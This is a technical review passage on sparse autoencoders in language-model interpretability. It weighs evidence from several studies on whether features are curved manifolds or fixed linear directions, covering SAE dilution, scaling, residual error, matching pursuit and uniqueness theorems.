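To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a data set from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments. They made each data point by choosing four shapes at random and adding together one point from each. They trained SAEs with 512 directions and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active. They tested how well each shape could be rebuilt from roughly as many directions as it has dimensions.

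The results were best when about four directions were active at each point, which matched the number of shapes in each data point. Unrelated shapes shared directions when fewer were active, and many of the active directions were redundant when there were more. For a real model, nobody knows how many shapes each data point contains.

Even the best setting probably did not fully capture the shapes. They span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once should take about ten active directions. The pattern of which directions were active together reproduced the true shapes most clearly when 8 to 16 were active, which fits this estimate better.

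The team next studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", varied the number, and plotted the activations. The activations for about 900 colour codes formed a curved bowl, with hue varying around it. Ages and temperatures each formed an open path, and the paper's summary lists both as lines. If those paths are nearly straight, they fit the LRH easily, and the colours, weekdays and years are harder to reconcile with it. When the researchers moved an activation along the temperature path, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly.

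They trained five types of SAE on this layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction of a shape kept improving as they allowed more directions, until the number was well above the shape's own dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute curves, spreading each one over more directions than its dimension requires.

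Most of the SAEs learned two kinds of features for calendar years. Some were active for years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues present these features as overlapping tiles on a curve. But "ends in 7" and "in the 1980s" are also reasonable yes-or-no features, and together they identify 1987. The plots alone cannot show whether the model builds the curve from such features or the SAE divides the curve into them.

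### Finding the pieces that belong together

If an SAE has broken a curve into pieces, researchers need a way to regroup them. The search that first found the circles of weekdays and months used cosine similarity to group SAE directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this can fail because directions that capture a plane may be perpendicular to each other, as may directions that cover distant parts of the same curve.

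They grouped directions by when they are active instead. Let sᵢ be 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it is not. They fitted a formula from physics, the Ising model, to these values:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together, after controlling for all the others, and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Capture should give positive values within a group, because the same directions are active along the whole curve. Clean tiling should give negative values, because different directions are active on different parts of the curve. Dilution should give a mixture of positive and negative values.

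The team compared five measures of similarity on nine SAE features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising values and a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity did not separate them. The test was small, and the team had used labels to pick the features.

Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the team had not looked for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because many directions in a diluted code belong to more than one pattern.

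### Could one curve fill the dictionary?

Tiling would be a bigger problem if it used up directions that other features need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled SAE training as the division of a fixed number of directions among features. The total loss is

L = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of directions it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it. An ordinary yes-or-no feature needs only one direction. If all features were of this kind, a larger SAE would simply find more of them, starting with the most common. On a curve, each extra direction can make the tiling a little finer. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a curve falls as n^(−β), so a small β means that the improvement is slow but long-lasting.

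Suppose that the most common feature is a curve, that all the others need one direction each, and that the i-th feature occurs i^(−1.5) times as often as the first. Giving the curve its n-th direction lowers the loss by about βn^(−1−β). Giving the i-th feature its only direction lowers it by i^(−1.5). The best allocation keeps these gains equal, so

i = (n^(1+β)/β)^(2/3).

With β = 0.05 and 100 million directions on the curve, the SAE would have found only about 2.9 million other features. In a simulation in the paper, an SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features.

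In the paper's general model, feature frequencies fall as i^(−1−α), so α is 0.5 in this example. The waste becomes severe in large SAEs only if β is smaller than α. Michaud and colleagues estimated both numbers but could not determine whether β is smaller than α in real SAEs.

To estimate β, they trained small SAEs on artificial shapes. On a circle, the SAEs could use dozens of directions before the loss stopped falling. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 directions. All the points on these shapes were the same distance from the origin. When the distance instead varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, one for each side of an axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this capture the strongest argument against the problem. The weekday circles in language models also vary in radius.

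To estimate α, they measured how quickly activity falls from the most common directions to rarer ones in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and rule out the severe case over that range. The estimate is weak either way, because an SAE's directions may not match the model's features one to one.

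If SAEs crowded directions onto curves, neighbouring directions would be almost parallel. On an evenly tiled circle, 26 directions are enough to push the cosine similarity between neighbours above 0.97. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, only 10 to 100 directions had a neighbour that close. In one SAE with 262,000 directions, none of these neighbours activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against heavy tiling of circles, although higher-dimensional surfaces can hold many more directions before neighbours become that similar. The dilution in Llama suggests that real SAEs use more directions than capture requires, but not that they waste millions.

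### What the leftover error contains

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The error is e = x − SAE(x), where x is the activation and SAE(x) is the SAE's reconstruction of it. They fitted a matrix to predict e from x on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The part of e that the matrix predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the non-linear error.

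If an SAE has no direction for a linear feature with value f and direction W, it leaves an error of fW. A linear readout can often recover f from the activation, so the missing feature should appear in the linear part of the error, which a matrix can predict from the activation. Such a matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The linear part shrank as SAEs grew, as it should if larger SAEs find features that smaller ones miss. In the middle layers, however, the non-linear part stayed roughly constant across SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active directions.

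An SAE can produce non-linear error even from a feature that lies along a straight line, so this error need not come from curved features. Suppose a feature lies along a single direction, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE reports values above 0.3 correctly but reports values below 0.3 as zero. The error then equals the feature's value below 0.3 and is zero above. The best straight-line prediction from the feature's value explains only 31% of the variance in this error, so the other 69% counts as non-linear. The non-linearity comes from the threshold, which the SAE needs to keep few directions active.

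There is evidence that this happens in practice. In one SAE, a linear map from the SAE's output explained about half of the non-linear error. Engels and colleagues caution that this result may be misleading, because the definition of the non-linear error already includes the SAE's output.

Small but real differences in other tests suggest that the non-linear error contains fewer undiscovered linear features than the linear error does. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the SAE for the non-linear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.

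The same study also found evidence for the LRH. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are either present or absent, its squared length is close to the sum of the squared lengths of the features present. A linear readout should then be able to predict this sum, and one did so almost perfectly. But a feature represented as a circle of fixed radius also adds a constant amount to the squared length whenever it is present, so this test can't rule out circular features.

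### Why some layers are harder to rebuild

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, asked whether the shape of the activations explains why SAEs work better at some layers than at others. They examined 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active directions, earlier work at OpenAI had described the error of an SAE with n directions as

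L = A·n^(−s) + B.

The exponent s sets how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. OpenAI's researchers found s = 0.181 at one layer of GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary there removed about 12% of the error above B.

Zaher and colleagues estimated s at each Gemma layer and compared it with four measurements of the activations, including intrinsic dimension and curvature (how far the activations depart from a flat plane). In the larger model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in s across 42 layers. But s and curvature both change gradually through a network, so they might match only because both depend on depth. To test this, the researchers left out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted s in those layers from the rest. Dimension and curvature together still gave an R² of 0.83 in one model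 and 0.96 in the other, better than any formula based on depth.

The four measurements are correlated in real models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in s and curvature explained 9%. For the error left by the largest dictionary, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

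Thus s was linked to dimension on the artificial surfaces, but most strongly to curvature in the Gemma layers. Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to B, which they had to leave out for Gemma because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate it. A large B flattens the fall in error and makes s look smaller, so curvature may predict the measured s because it raises B. At the six layers with enough SAE sizes to estimate B, it was larger where curvature and dimension were greater, but six layers are weak evidence. The larger Gemma Scope SAEs were also trained for longer, and nobody knows whether the remaining error would persist in a dictionary of unlimited size.

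These measurements describe the whole cloud of activations, not single features. Even if every feature is linear, the cloud can deviate from a plane because nearby activations can have different active features. The study is therefore good evidence that SAEs perform worse where activations have complicated shapes, but not that curved features cause those shapes. Similarly, in the model by Michaud and colleagues, error that falls steadily as the SAE grows could mean either that the SAE is learning rarer features or that it is using more latents to tile the same features more finely.

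### Choosing directions one at a time

Some of the error may come from the encoder, which reads all the directions at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this step with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Find the direction that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that direction's contribution.
3. Repeat the search on what is left, for a fixed number of steps.

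For example, suppose the dictionary contains A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.6, −0.8), and the activation is A alone. Its inner products with A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. A threshold that removes the false readings for B and C would also remove a real but weak B. Matching pursuit selects A first and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of zero, so it selects neither B nor C.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next direction tends to be nearly perpendicular to it. The method therefore suits a hierarchy in which each child feature is perpendicular to its parent but siblings may resemble each other. Costa and colleagues call this arrangement conditional orthogonality, and they tested the method on an artificial tree of concepts.

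Matching pursuit can also reach some features that no linear probe can. The small recurrent networks that store a sequence by size read it in much the same way, removing the largest token to reveal the next. Matching pursuit could read such a code too, as long as no symbol occurs twice. If one did, the first step would combine both copies into a single larger coefficient. The method therefore relaxes the assumption that features are linearly accessible but still represents each activation as a sum of fixed directions. (Lubana and colleagues' split into predictable and novel parts relaxes a different assumption, that tokens are independent.)

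Choosing better coefficients does not remove most of the non-linear error, at least with existing dictionaries. Engels and colleagues applied a related method, gradient pursuit, to Gemma Scope SAEs without retraining their directions. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, and the non-linear part hardly changed. Matching pursuit may still have a larger benefit when it is used during training, as Costa and colleagues do, because the directions can then adapt to it.

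### The case for fixed features

The strongest defence of fixed directions is the theory by Peng and colleagues, which treats features as atoms from a true dictionary of M directions, at most K of them active at once. Its uniqueness theorem concerns rival dictionaries that rebuild every representation exactly. If every set of K features occurs together, in varied enough strengths, then:

- No rival can manage with fewer than K active directions on every input.
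- A rival with M directions, at most K of them active, must be the same dictionary.
- A rival with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K on some inputs.

They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree alone, which takes the invented word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient once trees and pavements occur in enough combinations.

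The theorem requires every set of K features to occur together, but features such as "this word is Monday" and "this word is Tuesday" never occur together at a single token. The theorem therefore does not apply to the weekday circle in its usual form. This is less of a problem for the models that Peng and colleagues studied, which turn a whole text into one vector, because a text can mention several days.

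A real SAE is usually too small for the full dictionary and reconstructs activations only approximately. The recovery principle guarantees that even such an SAE, with m directions, approximately finds a feature if the feature is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the m-th. The proof assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the strengths of active features vary freely. It also requires the SAE to allow the right number of active directions, but it doesn't require any set of features to occur together.

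The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−1.5), the guarantee covers about m^(1/3) features for an SAE with m directions, ignoring constants. With 131,072 directions, that is only about 50 features. Simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share.

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions: many features in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts, and large enough SAEs should find both broad features and their subtypes. They tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions.

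About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 directions had a match in every larger SAE, where a match means a cosine of at least 0.7. Comparing the inputs on which features were active, rather than their directions, gave figures of 60% in the first model and 66% in the second.

One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five selections of text, including one with only Wikipedia-based data and one with none. Any two of the SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Any two sets of principal components fitted to the same selections shared at most 15%, and usually almost none. Principal components are a weak baseline, though, because they follow the largest overall variation in a data set rather than its recurring parts.

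**Broad and narrow features.** The researchers looked for features such as "begins with *a*" and "begins with *ap*". In the SAE with 512 directions, the best feature for *a* was active on 88% of words that begin with *ap*. With 2,048 directions this fell to 34%, and the broad feature seemed to have split into narrower ones. With 131,072 directions the broad feature returned, and the figure rose to 93%.

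The return of lost features in the largest SAE may have little to do with its size. That SAE could have 128 active directions, while the two smaller ones could have only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. This supports their explanation of splitting, but it also means the result does not show that a larger dictionary alone brings lost features back.

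Their explanation is that small SAEs learn "molecules", which combine several atoms. Suppose that "cat" activates the atoms for *pet* and *cat*, and "dog" activates those for *pet* and *dog*. An SAE with two directions for this family can learn *pet + cat* and *pet + dog*. It then needs only one active direction per animal, but has no feature for pets in general. With three directions it can learn *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately, but each animal then needs two active directions. A tight limit on active directions can therefore lead an SAE to keep the molecules even when its dictionary has room for the atoms. Similarly, the seven-direction solution for weekdays needs fewer active directions per day than the four-direction one.

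Peng and colleagues also argue that curves in embeddings do not refute fixed features. They took 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and selected 12 features related to months. They ignored the features' directions and kept only how strongly each feature was active on each date. Principal component analysis of these activations gave a curve resembling the one in the full embeddings. They found a similar match for 374 colours using eight colour features. The researchers chose the features, and which colours to keep, by looking at the data.

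This shows that a curve can come from features occurring together, without any pattern in their directions. Prieto and colleagues had made a related point with autoencoders that arranged separate month features in a circle. But features that each cover part of a real curve would pass this test too. If each feature covers a stretch of the year and overlaps with its neighbours, the position on the curve can be read from their strengths, whether or not the model treats the features as separate.

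### Telling the two accounts apart

Both sides can explain the main complaints about SAEs:

| What researchers see | If some features are curves | If features are fixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| A broad feature splits up in a larger SAE | Extra directions divide the curve into shorter stretches | A limit on active directions favours merging the broad feature with each subtype |
| Two SAEs find different features | Many tilings describe the same curve equally well | Only the most common features are sure to appear, and the rest can vary |
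| Related features have similar directions | They are neighbours on a curve | They are molecules that share an atom |

Bhalla and colleagues compared features across different types of SAE and found that the features' directions agreed little. But when they used only inputs whose representations form a single shape, such as the days of the week, the features' activity agreed closely. They conclude that SAEs preserve the shape even when they divide it into different features. The result would also be consistent with the model having a fixed set of features, if a few common ones account for most of the activity on those inputs and rarer ones cause the disagreement elsewhere.

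The accounts' predictions differ most clearly for a continuous feature, such as temperature, as the SAE grows. If temperature is a curve that the SAE tiles with directions, each direction should cover a shorter range as the dictionary grows, and neighbouring directions should become more alike. If the features are atoms, the set of directions should stop changing once the SAE is large enough and allows enough active directions, and similar directions should become less alike. In the first embedding model, Peng and colleagues saw the second pattern among features for words beginning with *a*. The median cosine fell from 0.14 with 32,768 directions to 0.01 with 131,072. But the number of active directions also doubled, and the initial letters of words do not form an obvious curve, so this result does not test the predictions for continuous features.

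Retraining the same SAE from different random starting points would be a second test. Tiles could begin and end at different temperatures in each run, while an atom such as "below freezing" should keep the same boundary. Weekdays are less suitable for this test, because an SAE with seven directions for seven days looks the same whether those directions are tiles or atoms. It would also help to know whether the roughly 30% of directions that did not persist in the embedding models lie on known curves.

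The two teams have not yet run these tests on the same model. Bhalla and colleagues studied single tokens inside Llama, where they already knew of curves, whereas Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts and suggest studying the residual stream next. Their main results are compatible, because most common features could be stable directions while a smaller number, such as colour, are curves that SAEs break into pieces.
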